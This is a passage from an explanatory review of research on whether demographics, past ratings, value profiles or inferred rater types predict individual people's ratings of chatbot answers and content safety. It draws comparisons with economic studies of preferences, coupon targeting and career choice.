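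| *Demographic-Aware Experts* | Some, not reported separately | Yes, with a different design | Lowest error on toxicity, mixed elsewhere |
| Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) | Yes, in one of the two tests | Yes | Small gain for familiar raters, almost none for new ones |

Only the last study tests new raters separately, and it found almost no benefit. The gains in the other studies might disappear with new raters, so they don't contradict this result.

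### Too few raters to learn from

The result for new raters could also be negative because the datasets contain too few people, no matter how many ratings each person gave. In the safety data, the full panel of 123 raters has 48 combinations of gender, race, age and education, but the model trained on 86 raters, which is fewer than two per combination on average.

The cleaned safety data include nine Asian women, about six of whom would end up in the training set. The average strictness of six people has a standard error of about 0.4 standard deviations, so their average would have to differ from everyone else's by about 0.8 standard deviations to stand out from chance. That would be a large difference, even though it would account for only about 5% of the variation in strictness. A model trained on these data could easily miss a smaller but still important difference.

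The problem also affects simpler demographic effects. Suppose demographics truly explain 9% of the differences in raters' strictness in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, which is roughly what the corrected regression suggests. An ordinary regression with 16 demographic coefficients, fitted to the 183 training raters, would explain only about 1% of the differences among new raters, because errors in the estimated coefficients would cancel most of the benefit. A fine-tuned language model works differently, but it also has to learn about groups from 183 people. We should therefore expect a gain close to zero in this task even if the demographic effects are real.

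The 30 training runs measure how much a score depends on the random start of training, but each task apparently uses only one split of raters into training and test groups. The confidence intervals therefore don't reflect how much the score depends on which 25 or 53 people were in the test group.

This objection applies much less to the sentiment task. By the same calculation, a regression fitted to its 1,036 training raters would preserve about 8 of the 9 percentage points. Demographics barely helped there either, which is the best evidence in the study that their effects on new raters are small. But many of the sentiment raters have similar demographics. The ten most common profiles cover 44% of them, and all ten belong to White people aged 50 to 79. Differences between young and old raters, or between ethnic groups, would have been hard to learn from this sample.

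So the study shows that data from a few hundred raters isn't enough to make demographics useful for predicting how new raters will judge. Groups may still judge differently, and demographics might help with a larger dataset. Kumar and colleagues' 17,280 raters would allow a much stronger test. Researchers could hold out several thousand raters and compare predictions based on the comment alone with predictions that add real or shuffled demographics.

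### Learning from a person's own judgments

A developer who wants to predict a particular person's ratings can also ask that person for a few. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), presented at the dialogue-research conference SIGDIAL, collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators. For each judgment, an annotator compared two chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness and either picked one or chose "neutral". Twenty-one annotators judged each quality, including ten who judged both, and each made 100 judgments per quality.

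The researchers set aside 60 of each person's 100 judgments for testing. They gave a language model one to eight of the other 40 as examples and asked it to predict the test judgments. Some versions also included the person's spoken explanations, recorded while they watched a replay of their own work, or a log of their clicks and reading times. With four models, this made 64 versions.

| Prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
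|---|---|---|
| No examples, average of four models | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| The person's own examples, average of 64 versions | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| The person's most frequent label every time | 49.9% | 46.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight examples with explanations | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The recommended version's largest gain is 9.9 percentage points, for harmlessness. This is probably an overestimate, because He and colleagues picked this version out of 64 using the same test judgments. On average, the predictions were not significantly better than always guessing the person's most frequent label. Explanations helped, but they took about five times as long to collect as the logs. The logs often made the predictions worse.

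Some of the benefit comes from knowing the individual. Examples from the person being predicted gave accuracy 2.8 points higher for harmlessness and 4.4 points higher for helpfulness than examples from other annotators. But much of what the model learned may be how often somebody chooses "neutral". The annotators chose it in 44% of their harmlessness judgments, while the models without examples chose it in only 1 or 2%. One annotator's average accuracy rose from 12% to 53%, presumably because that person often chose "neutral". Across all versions, average accuracy on harmlessness rose for ten annotators and fell for eleven.

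The tendency to choose "neutral" seems stable. Among the ten people who judged both qualities, the rate of "neutral" choices in one task correlated at 0.73 with the rate in the other. Like strictness, this tendency describes how people use a scale and reveals little about which answers they like.

When a person disagreed with the majority, He and colleagues' model predicted their label about 36% of the time, only slightly better than the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels. This additional evidence for individual prediction looks stronger than it is when the model is compared with one that always follows the majority, because that model would never be right in these cases.

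Kirk and colleagues had much more data in their study of returning PRISM participants. They fine-tuned a Llama model on all the PRISM ratings and learned a small set of numbers for each participant to adjust the model's answers to that person. For a new person, the method uses a generic setting learned from everyone, without using demographics.

After one message, participants preferred the individually adjusted model 31.8% of the time, against 28.5% for a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings, 22.0% for the original Llama model and 17.7% for versions prompted with a description of the participant. The difference between the top two was borderline (p = 0.054 after correction). On the 100-point scale, training on pooled ratings alone produced 4.3 of the 5.8 points gained over the original model, so about three-quarters of the improvement came from learning what people in general like.

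The individual part may be larger than this suggests. The participants' tastes seem to have been fairly stable, since 92% still agreed with the description of their ideal AI they had written two years earlier. Kirk and colleagues point out that a model trained on pooled ratings can adapt to people indirectly, because different people ask different questions. If people who like blunt answers tend to ask about politics, the model can learn to answer political questions bluntly.

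They also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, imitate each participant using their demographics, values and stated preferences. When it read the participant's four conversations, it picked their favourite model 40.1% of the time. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and participants' own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. When GPT-4o held its own conversations instead, its accuracy was 32.3%, about the same as always naming the most popular model. Yet in both cases, the overall popularity scores it produced for the four models correlated with the human ones at 0.98 or more.

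## Rater types inferred from past ratings

Learning one person's taste from scratch takes many ratings, and most datasets have few per person. If people fell into a handful of latent types, a few ratings might be enough to identify someone's type, and the ratings of others of that type would then predict the person's remaining ratings.

### Sorting people by their votes

The standard method is called expectation–maximisation. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, used it to fit a separate reward model to each inferred type, and Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, write out a version that trains a separate language model for each. The steps don't depend on what people are judging:

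1. Pick a number of types, and guess how common each one is and how its members vote.
2. For every rater, work out the chance of belonging to each type, given all of that rater's votes.
3. Re-estimate how common each type is by averaging these chances. Re-estimate how its members vote from everybody's votes, weighted by each rater's chance of belonging to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

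Step 2 is Bayes' rule. The chance that a rater belongs to type k is

(share of type k × chance that type k would cast these votes) / (the same product, summed over all types)

Suppose each rater judges five items, and half the raters call four of them unsafe while the other half call one unsafe. We start with a poor guess that there are two equally common types of rater, who say "unsafe" 60% and 40% of the time. Under this guess, a rater with four "unsafe" votes has a 77% chance of being the first type. Re-estimating the two rates with raters weighted by these probabilities gives 66% and 34%. A second round raises the 77% chance to 88% and moves the rates to 73% and 27%. After a few more rounds, the rates settle near 79% and 21%.

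Now suppose we already know that there are two equally common types of rater, whose members call items unsafe 70% and 30% of the time. A new rater rates five items and calls four of them unsafe. A rater of the first type would give those ratings with probability 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.072, and a rater of the second type with probability 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.0057. The chance that the new rater is of the first type is therefore 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.0057) ≈ 93%.

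If a demographic trait is 1.5 times as common in the first type as in the second, learning that a rater has it raises the estimated probability that the rater belongs to the first type only from 50% to 60%. A single "unsafe" vote would have raised it to 70%.

The trait explains votes even less well. If 60% of the first type and 40% of the second have the trait, people with it call 54% of items unsafe and people without it 46%. The trait accounts for only 0.6% of the variance in single votes, while the type accounts for 16%. Most of the variance is within the types. Two people of the same type disagree about an item 42% of the time, compared with 50% for two people picked at random.

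The procedure can find different types depending on its starting guesses. It also returns as many types as the researcher asks for, even if the population has no distinct types, so the researcher has to judge the number by how well the types predict ratings left out of the fit.

### One vote each is not enough

The calculation above relied on knowing that one person cast all five votes. Many preference datasets don't record which votes came from the same person, and without that information rater types can be impossible to detect.

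Chidambaram and colleagues prove this for two-way choices. If half the population likes long answers, the other half likes short ones equally strongly, and each person compares one long and one short answer, the votes split 50–50, just as they would if everyone tossed a coin. Collecting more single votes wouldn't help, because the divided population and the coin-tossing one produce the same percentages for every possible pair.

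Their remedy is to add a third answer of medium length. People who choose at random will pick it a third of the time, while a population divided between a taste for long answers and a taste for short ones will mostly pick the long or the short one. Under fairly mild conditions, one three-way choice per person is enough to recover the distribution of tastes in the population. The proof assumes that people score answers by adding up known features, which real people may not do. The method also recovers only how common each taste is, so a developer still needs several votes from a particular person to find out which taste that person has.

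A 50–50 split may reflect stable disagreement or noise. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third possibility, that nobody has a preference and the form forced everyone to pick. It shows that anonymous two-way votes can't distinguish these three cases, however many votes there are. A "no preference" button would reveal the ties, and repeated votes by the same people would separate stable disagreement from noise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly proves that a broad class of statistical methods can't reliably estimate how much people's preferences vary without information about who cast which vote. A company that strips rater IDs from its data therefore loses most of the evidence about rater types.

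### What past ratings reveal about a person

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues measured how much different descriptions of a rater help a model predict that rater's judgments. They randomly split each person's ratings into two parts, used one to describe the person, and had the model predict the other.

The researchers tried three kinds of description of a rater. The first was the rater's past ratings. The second was a value profile, a list of values and beliefs, such as "profanity tolerance" or "discomfort with stereotyping", that the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote after reading the past ratings. The third was the rater's recorded characteristics. For each kind, they fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 2 9B, on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, using five random splits. The test raters were therefore all held out from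 training, although the model received some of their past ratings as input.

The measure of success is usable information. A model's loss on a rating is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the person actually chose, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. Usable information is the fall in average loss on the test ratings when the model is given a description of the rater:

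usable information = loss without a description − loss with a description

In the example with two types, a model with no information about the rater gives each answer a 50% chance and has a loss of 0.693 nats. Adding the rater's type reduces the loss by 0.082 nats, to 0.611. Adding the demographic trait instead reduces it by 0.003. For yes-or-no ratings with small effects, doubling the reduction in nats gives roughly the share of variance explained.

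| Data | Raters | Recorded characteristics | One past rating | Value profile | Many past ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US opinions (OpinionQA, one survey) | 10,000 | 0.128 | 0.023 | 0.117 | 0.158 |
| Toxicity (Kumar and colleagues) | 864 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.079 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES-990) | 160 | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.074 | 0.105 |
| Moral judgments (ValuePrism) | 4,500 | not recorded | 0.114 | 0.286 | 0.305 |
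| UK opinions (Habermas) | 259 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.042 |
| Chatbot preferences (PRISM) | 1,400 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.009 |

"Many" means up to 32 ratings in the first two rows and in ValuePrism, up to 16 in DICES, and up to eight in the last two rows.

Past ratings are generally the most informative, followed by value profiles and then recorded characteristics. In the four large datasets, profiles retain between 71% and 94% of the information in the ratings they were written from. For toxicity and chatbot safety, a single past rating was more useful than all the recorded characteristics combined. The toxicity figures, 0.079 for past ratings and 0.003 for characteristics, happen to be almost the same as those for the type and the trait in the invented example.

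OpinionQA is the exception. Its recorded characteristics were more informative than the value profiles, and as informative as between eight and sixteen past answers. But these characteristics include political party and ideology. Ideology alone provided 0.091 nats of information and party 0.069, compared with 0.004 for race and 0.002 each for sex and education. A set of characteristics that the paper classes as identity rather than values provided 0.015 nats, about a tenth of the information in past answers. Political characteristics therefore mostly account for the exception, as one would expect in a survey with many political questions.

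### Information that a model fails to use

These figures depend on the model as well as on the raters, which is why Sorensen and colleagues call the information "usable". In DICES, the profiles that Gemini wrote improved predictions by 0.074 nats over no description. When two smaller Gemma models wrote the profiles from the same kind of ratings, predictions were worse than with no description, by 0.015 and 0.038 nats. The smaller models' summaries lost useful information that the past ratings contained.

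A similar problem may affect predictions from recorded characteristics. In the toxicity data, knowing how important religion was to the rater improved predictions by 0.010 nats, but using all 18 characteristics together improved them by only 0.003. In principle, extra information can't make a person harder to predict, so the model evidently failed to learn which of the 18 mattered. Religion also had the largest odds ratio in Kumar and colleagues' own regression, so its effect is probably real. Even so, 0.010 nats is only about 2% of the disagreement.

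OpinionQA also has the advantage of more raters. Its model could learn what demographic and political groups think from about 5,000 people, while the DICES model had about 80, too few to learn much about any group. This shortage affects value profiles less, because a profile such as "high tolerance for offensive language" describes how somebody will rate, and a language model can make some use of it without training on similar raters. The near-zero result for demographics in DICES is therefore weaker evidence than the table suggests, and much less secure than the gain from past ratings.

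The PRISM row deserves little weight. The study used only one comparison per PRISM conversation, about six per person, and the profiles seem to hold 220% of the information in the ratings Gemini used to write them. Noise is a more likely explanation, though a summary can occasionally be easier for a model to use than the raw material. In one of the PRISM tests, telling the model whether participants had indirectly used language models raised the loss by 0.149 nats, with a margin of error almost as large. The researchers also put little weight on the PRISM and Habermas results.

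Past ratings also leave most of the uncertainty unexplained, removing only 14 to 16% of the loss in OpinionQA, DICES and the toxicity data. Some of the remaining loss is surely noise, but this experiment can't measure how much. A value profile written from a dozen ratings will miss opinions on subjects those ratings didn't cover, and a better model might extract more from the same ratings. The paper therefore goes too far in suggesting that whatever remains after a value profile be treated as irreducible random variation.

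### Two clusters or one scale?

To sort raters into types, Sorensen and colleagues then took 100 random value profiles as candidates and used their trained model to predict every item's rating under each one. An algorithm searched for the two, four or eight profiles that best predicted the training raters' ratings when each rater was assigned to the best-fitting profile. They assigned new raters the same way, based on their past ratings. Unlike expectation–maximisation, this method puts each rater wholly in one cluster. Its advantage is that raters don't need to have judged any of the same items.

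The table shows how much of the information in past ratings the clusters kept. The last row is a calculation for comparison, explained below.

| Data | Two clusters | Four clusters | Eight clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 60% | 88% | 93% |
| OpinionQA | 56% | 69% | 77% |
| Toxicity | −5% | 37% | 46% |
| Moral judgments | 0% | 20% | 23% |
| A single bell-shaped scale with no types | 64% | 88% | 97% |

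For two clusters in OpinionQA, the paper's text gives 51% instead of 56%. With either figure, knowing a person's cluster is about half as good as having many of their past ratings. In DICES, eight clusters beat the individually written profiles (0.098 nats against 0.074). The clusters had an advantage because the algorithm gave each rater the cluster whose profile best predicted their past votes, and nobody checked the individual profiles this way.

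In OpinionQA, the two clusters largely match people's ideology. One consists almost entirely of self-described conservatives and the other mostly of self-described liberals, although the algorithm was not given anyone's ideology. Asking people for their ideology gave about as much information (0.091 nats) as the clusters did (0.088). One survey question therefore captures most of the difference between these types, so they are not unobserved heterogeneity.

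In DICES, by contrast, when the researchers divided the raters into four clusters, each had much the same mix of gender, age, ethnicity, education and country. Two clusters also predicted ratings better than grouping people by country, the most informative characteristic in that dataset. The comparison gives the clusters a slight advantage, since the researchers assigned people to them based on their ratings. But the result fits Homan and colleagues' finding that DICES raters differ in their sensitivity to harm in ways that their recorded demographics mostly don't predict.

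The two DICES clusters differ mainly in strictness. The profile of one includes "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior" and a narrow definition of toxicity, while the other mentions a strong reaction to overt negativity and sensitivity to potential harm. Both describe a rater who cares more about intentions than about impact, and one includes "Inconsistency in application of criteria" among the rater's values. These descriptions are a language model's guesses, so they shouldn't be taken as what the raters believe.

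If the clusters mostly reflect strictness, they may not be distinct types of rater. Suppose raters are spread in a bell curve along a single scale from lenient to strict, with no gaps. Cutting the scale in half and treating everyone in each half as identical still captures 64% of the variance in strictness. The best division into four groups captures 88%, and the best division into eight captures 97%. These are close to the DICES figures of 60%, 88% and 93%.

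The match may be partly luck, because the paper measures information and this calculation measures variance. Still, it shows that we would expect two clusters to keep roughly 60% of the information even in a population without any types. The results fit raters who differ by degree, as people do in height, just as well as they fit the researchers' suggestion that most raters may fall into one of very few modes. To tell these apart, researchers would have to check whether few individual raters lie between the clusters.

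The toxicity data don't fit either pattern well. Two clusters were no better than none, and eight kept less than half of the information. The paper suggests that people may differ in many separate ways, such as their tolerance of swearing and of stereotypes, or that the search may have missed the best clusters. The first explanation is plausible because different attitudes predicted ratings of different posts in Sap and colleagues' study. But simply splitting raters into strict and lenient groups should have helped at least a little, so the lack of any improvement with two clusters points to a problem with the search or with its 100 candidate profiles.

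In the moral-judgment dataset, ValuePrism, the "raters" are about 4,500 values, rights and duties, each treated as if it were a person. Unsurprisingly, these don't reduce to eight clusters either, but that result provides no evidence about people.

### Types in choices between two answers

A strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same answer. Rater types have so far been harder to find when people choose between answers, as we would expect if the clusters in DICES come mostly from differences in strictness.

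Prolific tried to infer rater types from the HUMAINE votes. It used mixture models with latent preference classes, which assume that raters fall into several groups that like different kinds of answers, but these didn't raise its prediction accuracy above the usual 66%. Using an AI judge that read both answers changed the accuracy by only about one percentage point, whether or not the judge also read the rater's own earlier reasoning.

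However, the data were poorly suited to testing preference classes. Only 9,681 of HUMAINE's roughly 23,700 participants made two or more comparisons in the votes that Prolific analysed, and 2,386 made five or more. Someone who votes once can't be placed in a class before that vote. Even in the simple example with types at 70% and 30%, going by the majority of a person's votes would place 84% of people correctly after five votes and 92% after eleven.

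Prolific did find patterns in how people judge. It sorted 48,864 votes with a clear winner by how the rater's verdicts on the four narrower qualities compared with the overall vote. In about 42% of votes, called a "sweep", the rater preferred the overall winner on nearly every quality. In 41%, a "focus", the rater preferred the winner on some qualities and called the rest a tie. In the other 17%, a "flip", the rater preferred the loser on at least one quality. A finer division has about 15 patterns.

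People repeat the same pattern about 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. This figure must refer mainly to the finer patterns, because 2.7 times 42% is more than 100%. If a pattern accounts for one vote in 15, a person who has shown it once would show it again in about 18% of their other votes. So people have a stable tendency, but they usually switch to another pattern. Prolific also grouped people with at least five comparisons into five kinds of evaluator. It calls the two largest groups "Selective Reasoners" (about 40%) and "Decisive Sweepers" (27%).

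These styles are almost unrelated to demographics (a Cramér's V of about 0.05), and Prolific reports that a model's share of wins against another can differ by 25 to 40 percentage points between styles, far more than between demographic groups. This doesn't show that styles explain the disagreement that demographics leave unexplained, because Prolific computes the style of a vote from the vote itself. If model A writes more pleasantly and model B is more accurate, people who choose A will tend to say that it won on communication style, so Prolific will classify many of their votes as decided by communication style. Model A will then win most votes of that kind because of how they were classified. Demographic differences can't be inflated in this way, because a person's age, for example, is fixed before they vote.

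Prolific acknowledges that a style describes a judgment and doesn't predict it. A fair comparison would infer each person's style from some of their votes and use it to predict the winners in the rest. The nearest results are failed attempts to predict winners from people's past judgments, which suggest that most of the 25 to 40 points would disappear.

Some of the recurrence could also come from how people fill in forms. A participant in a hurry might click the same model for all five questions every time, which would count as a sweep. Styles also vary by topic. Flips over trust are more common in conversations about health and law, so people may repeat a style because they return to the same topic. Prolific says the styles recur across topics, but doesn't report how much of the 2.7 remains when the topic changes.

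Past behaviour predicts whether a rater will name a winner or call a tie better than it predicts any other habit. Prolific measures this by the probability that its model ranks a randomly chosen vote with a winner above a randomly chosen tie; guessing would score 0.5. Adding the rater's own history raised the score from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70. The tendency to name a winner resembles strictness more than taste, as does the habit of answering "neutral" among He and colleagues' annotators.

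*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* looked for individual tastes more directly. Its method represents every answer as a long list of numbers from a reward model, then learns one direction in that space that everybody tends to like, plus an adjustment for each person. If there were distinct types of rater, members of the same type would have similar adjustments. The researchers applied the method to PRISM and to 200 people from Community Alignment, a five-country dataset, who had a median of 225 comparisons.

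In Community Alignment, removing all the personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the adjustments didn't help even for people with more than 200 comparisons. For new people, adjustments learned from five comparisons made predictions about 1.2 points worse than using the shared direction. The shared direction was about three points better than the original reward model, so the votes did contain useful information, but it was about preferences people had in common.

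The method can find individual tastes when they are strong. The researchers created artificial users who often wanted opposite things, and each user's own direction predicted their choices about 40 points better than another user's. Planting an artificial preference in the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. Large, simple differences in taste are therefore unlikely in either dataset, at least among the features the reward model represents. Weaker differences could still exist. The reward model may also have lost features people disagree about during training, because it was trained to predict what people generally prefer.

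The evidence that raters fall into a few types comes mainly from political opinions, where the types roughly correspond to ideology, and from safety ratings, where they roughly correspond to how strict raters are. Nobody has yet found a set of types that predicts which chatbot answer a new person will choose.

### Hidden context

Rater types would matter to a developer even if nobody could identify who belongs to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when a reward model learns from people who differ in ways it has no information about. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't part of the model's input. Examples include the rater's type, the rater's income, the day of the week and the instructions the rater was following.

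They give the example of a chatbot that advises American school students about college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and would rather read something else. The model learns to leave the grant out, which slightly improves the answers for most students and badly hurts the few who need the money.

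As an invented example, suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10 points. The average user gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so the chatbot should mention it. But votes don't record how much each user cares, so mentioning the grant loses, with 80% of the votes against it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard reward models rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of votes it would win against each of the others. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from pairwise comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. *The Sign Estimator* similarly criticizes the standard approach for giving weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

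To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. From this they calculate a version of r²:

r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average variance within an answer's range)

They attribute the rest of the variation, 1 − r², to hidden context. They tested the measure on a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in one half and the less harmful answer in the other. One version of their method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness half and 0.77 for the harmlessness half. When they combined the halves without labelling them for the model, r² fell to 0.53, so the measure had detected the difference between the two kinds of rating.

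The r² can't be used to estimate how much people differ, though. The paper's definition of hidden context includes a rater's momentary slips, because they affect the rating and are missing from the input. An r² of 0.53 could therefore come from two types of raters with opposite tastes or from one type of very careless raters. The r² also depends on the method. A second version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three datasets.

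If there really were only a few types, a developer could train a separate reward model for each and ask new users a handful of questions to find out which one suits them. Where it can't ask, it could follow Chidambaram and colleagues and train a single model that limits how much any type loses compared with a model made for that type alone. Both options would take much less work than learning each person's taste.

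Even if raters fell into a few types, members of the same type could still disagree, and their disagreement might not be just noise. In the example with rates of 70% and 30%, the type leaves 84% of the variance in votes unexplained. Some of that could come from stable opinions about particular items, which would take more types or more ratings per person to uncover.

Demographics would still matter if developers used rater types. In the Pell Grant example, the hidden type is a matter of income, so a developer who had recorded income could have found the problem. Even when types and groups overlap only a little, a chatbot that fails one type can fail noticeably more people in one group than in another.

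## Observed and unobserved differences in studies of economic choice

Economists and marketing researchers were separating recorded from unrecorded differences between people long before anyone rated chatbots. Rossi and Allenby (2003), in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing*, describe a standard way to do it. Each person gets a number, such as their sensitivity to price, which the model splits in two:

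price sensitivity = B · z + u

Here z is the person's recorded characteristics, B is the effect of each one, and u is whatever makes the person differ from others with the same characteristics. The formula would describe a rater if strictness replaced price sensitivity. A large variance in u means a lot of unobserved heterogeneity.

### Risk, patience and trust in 76 countries

Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, measured six traits in about 80,000 people: patience, risk taking, altruism, trust, positive reciprocity (returning favours) and negative reciprocity (punishing unfair treatment). The polling company Gallup interviewed nationally representative samples in 76 countries, typically about 1,000 people in each.

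Most of the measures combine people's descriptions of themselves with a hypothetical choice. For risk taking, interviewers asked people to choose between a sure payment and a 50% chance of a fixed prize. They raised the sure payment when someone chose the gamble and lowered it when someone chose the payment. The researchers had selected questions that predicted choices in earlier experiments with real stakes.

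The last two columns of the table are in standard deviations. The age comparison is calculated from the published coefficients.

| Trait | Variance between countries | Variance explained by country, age, gender and self-rated maths skill | Women compared with men | Age 70 compared with age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 17% | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Risk taking | 9.0% | 17% | −0.17 | −0.58 |
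| Positive reciprocity | 12.0% | 13% | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Negative reciprocity | 7.0% | 11% | −0.13 | −0.38 |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 13% | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| Trust | 8.2% | 11% | +0.07 | +0.20 |

Country explains about a tenth of the variance on average, although most pairs of countries differ. Falk and colleagues compared all 2,850 pairs and, for every trait, found a difference significant at the 1% level in at least 78% of them.

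The gender difference in risk taking is also widespread but predicts little about individuals. Women were less willing than men to take risks in 95% of countries, and the difference was significant at the 10% level in 82% of those countries. Yet a gap of 0.17 standard deviations explains only about 0.7% of the variance. If we picked a woman and a man at random, the woman would be more willing to take risks about 45% of the time.

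Age matters more for risk taking than for patience, but its relationship with patience depends on the country. In OECD countries, which are mostly rich, patience rises with age and then falls, while elsewhere it only falls. A regression that assumes the same age effect for everyone cannot capture this difference, and the additive regressions on toxicity ratings have the same limitation.

To measure cognitive ability, Falk and colleagues asked people how far they agreed, on an 11-point scale, that they were good at maths. A rating five points higher is associated with 0.23 standard deviations more risk taking and 0.14 more patience. People who rated themselves higher at maths also scored higher on the other four traits, including both altruism and the willingness to take revenge. Some of them may simply tend to choose high numbers. Consistent with this, the relationship is strongest for trust,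 which the survey measured with a single self-rating, and weakest for patience, which it measured mostly through hypothetical choices. But the researchers cite evidence that such self-ratings correlate with measured ability, so this habit is probably not the whole explanation.

At least 83% of the variance in every trait remains unexplained. Part of this is noise, since people's answers to single questions like these typically correlate at only 0.5 to 0.6 with their answers when asked again later. If about 55% of the variance is stable, country accounts for roughly 25% of the stable variance in patience, compared with 13.5% of the total. By the same calculation, country, age, gender and maths skill together account for about 31% of the stable variance in risk taking, which would leave more than two-thirds of it as unobserved heterogeneity in this regression.

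The measured traits are also related to behaviour. Patient people were more likely to save, and people willing to take risks were more likely to be self-employed and to smoke. So a trait can matter for behaviour even when age and gender predict that trait poorly.

Demographics can explain little of the variation in people's choices even when the model of choice is more complicated. *All over the map* (2019) used a more flexible model of risk preferences than earlier work and still found that recorded characteristics explained little of the variance between individuals. It did find that gender and height had stable correlations with risk preferences, mostly with likelihood-dependence, its term for how much a person's attitude to a gamble changes with the odds. For example, someone might buy lottery tickets but refuse a bet they would win nine times out of ten. A gender difference of this kind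 would be larger for some gambles than for others, just as two groups of raters may disagree only about particular items.

The choice of measure also affects the results. In *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences*, Becker, Borner and colleagues (2026) compared the available global datasets and found broadly similar patterns but systematic differences between methods. For example, the World Values Survey asks whether children should learn thrift, which sounds like a question about patience. Falk and colleagues found that, across 60 countries, its results correlated at only 0.09 with their own measure of patience. A researcher who relied on the thrift question could wrongly conclude that patience has little to do with how people behave.

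### Coupons for individual households

A supermarket can send every household the same coupon or adjust the discount to each one. Targeted marketing traditionally assumed that customers fall into uniform segments that demographics can identify. In *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing* (1996), Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby tested how useful demographics are. They fitted a model that included recorded and unrecorded differences between households, then calculated how much a seller could earn from coupons based on different kinds of information.

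Knowing just one purchase by each household made net revenue from coupons 50% higher than with a uniform coupon. With a fairly short purchase history, the gain was 2.5 times that from a uniform coupon. Demographics added little. Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal (2021) later confirmed this in *Optimal Price Targeting*, using more demographic variables and more flexible models.

An invented example shows why past choices can overtake a profile so quickly. Suppose demographics explain 10% of the variance in households' price sensitivity, and one purchase, although a noisy guide, explains 20%. If price sensitivity follows a bell curve and the noise is independent from one purchase to the next, the shares are as follows:

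| Purchases observed | Explained by purchases alone | Explained by purchases and demographics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 27% |
| 10 | 71% | 72% |

Demographics are most useful for a household that has never bought anything. After ten purchases they add only about one percentage point, although they are as strongly related to price sensitivity as before. Similarly, a rater's demographic profile may help a little when the rater has just signed up and be nearly redundant after a few dozen ratings.

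However, the estimate of a 2.5-fold gain has a weakness. Smith and colleagues explain that the usual method uses the same demand model to choose each household's coupon and to estimate the resulting profit. If the model wrongly estimates that a household responds strongly to discounts, the method will send that household a coupon and then predict a profit from it.

Smith and colleagues avoided this in their own study of supermarket records of mayonnaise purchases. They tested each pricing policy on purchases left out of the fit, counting only trips on which the actual price matched the one the policy would have chosen. To correct for how often each price occurred, they gave more weight to trips with rare prices. If a discount was available on a quarter of trips, each of those trips would count four times. The method still assumes that, after accounting for recorded market conditions, the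 price on a given trip was unrelated to how much the customer would have bought at each price.

The best policy came from a hierarchical model and earned 16.7% more profit than a uniform coupon. The model estimates each household's preferences from its own purchases and those of other households. Purchase histories greatly improved profits across the models. Several machine-learning models that used only demographics to distinguish between customers did worse than the uniform coupon. The 16.7% gain is in profit from mayonnaise, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2.5-fold gain in extra revenue from coupons.

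This test covered future purchases by the same households, so it resembles the tests on familiar raters more than those on held-out raters. Demographics should help most with new customers, but the study doesn't show how much.

Smith and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well a model predicted purchases and how much profit its prices made. This may be because a model can predict purchases well by learning who likes mayonnaise, without learning who would buy it only at a discount. Likewise, a chatbot developer's model might predict raters' votes slightly better without producing answers that users like more.

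### Four types of young men

Keane and Wolpin (1997), in *The Career Decisions of Young Men*, used latent types to explain careers. They had 11 years of records on about 1,400 white American men, starting at around age 16. Each year, a man could attend school, take a white-collar or blue-collar job, join the military or stay at home. The model assumes that he picks the option with the highest expected value over the rest of his life, including the effect of education and experience on his later wages.

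Every man in the model belongs to one of four types, which differ in the skills and tastes they already have at 16. One type might have more talent for office work, and another might dislike school. The researchers inferred the types from the men's choices and wages, much as others infer rater types from past ratings. They set each type's size, skills and tastes to make the observed careers as likely as possible.

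Differences already present at age 16 accounted for about 90% of the variance in lifetime utility, the model's measure of how well a man's life goes. Later luck accounted for the rest. Recorded family background, including the mother's education and the family's income, was related to a man's type but was a poor proxy for it.

The 90% refers to variance in lifetime outcomes, and a man's type may explain much less of the variance in each year's choices. The model treats luck as independent from year to year, so good and bad years largely cancel out over a lifetime, while the effects of the type persist. Suppose a type explains 20% of the variance in how well a single year goes and luck explains the other 80%. In a 40-year average, luck's contribution to the variance shrinks from 0.80 to 0.02 while the type's stays at 0.20, so the type explains about 91% of the variance. Averaging a rater's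 scores over many items likewise increases the share of variance explained by the rater's strictness.

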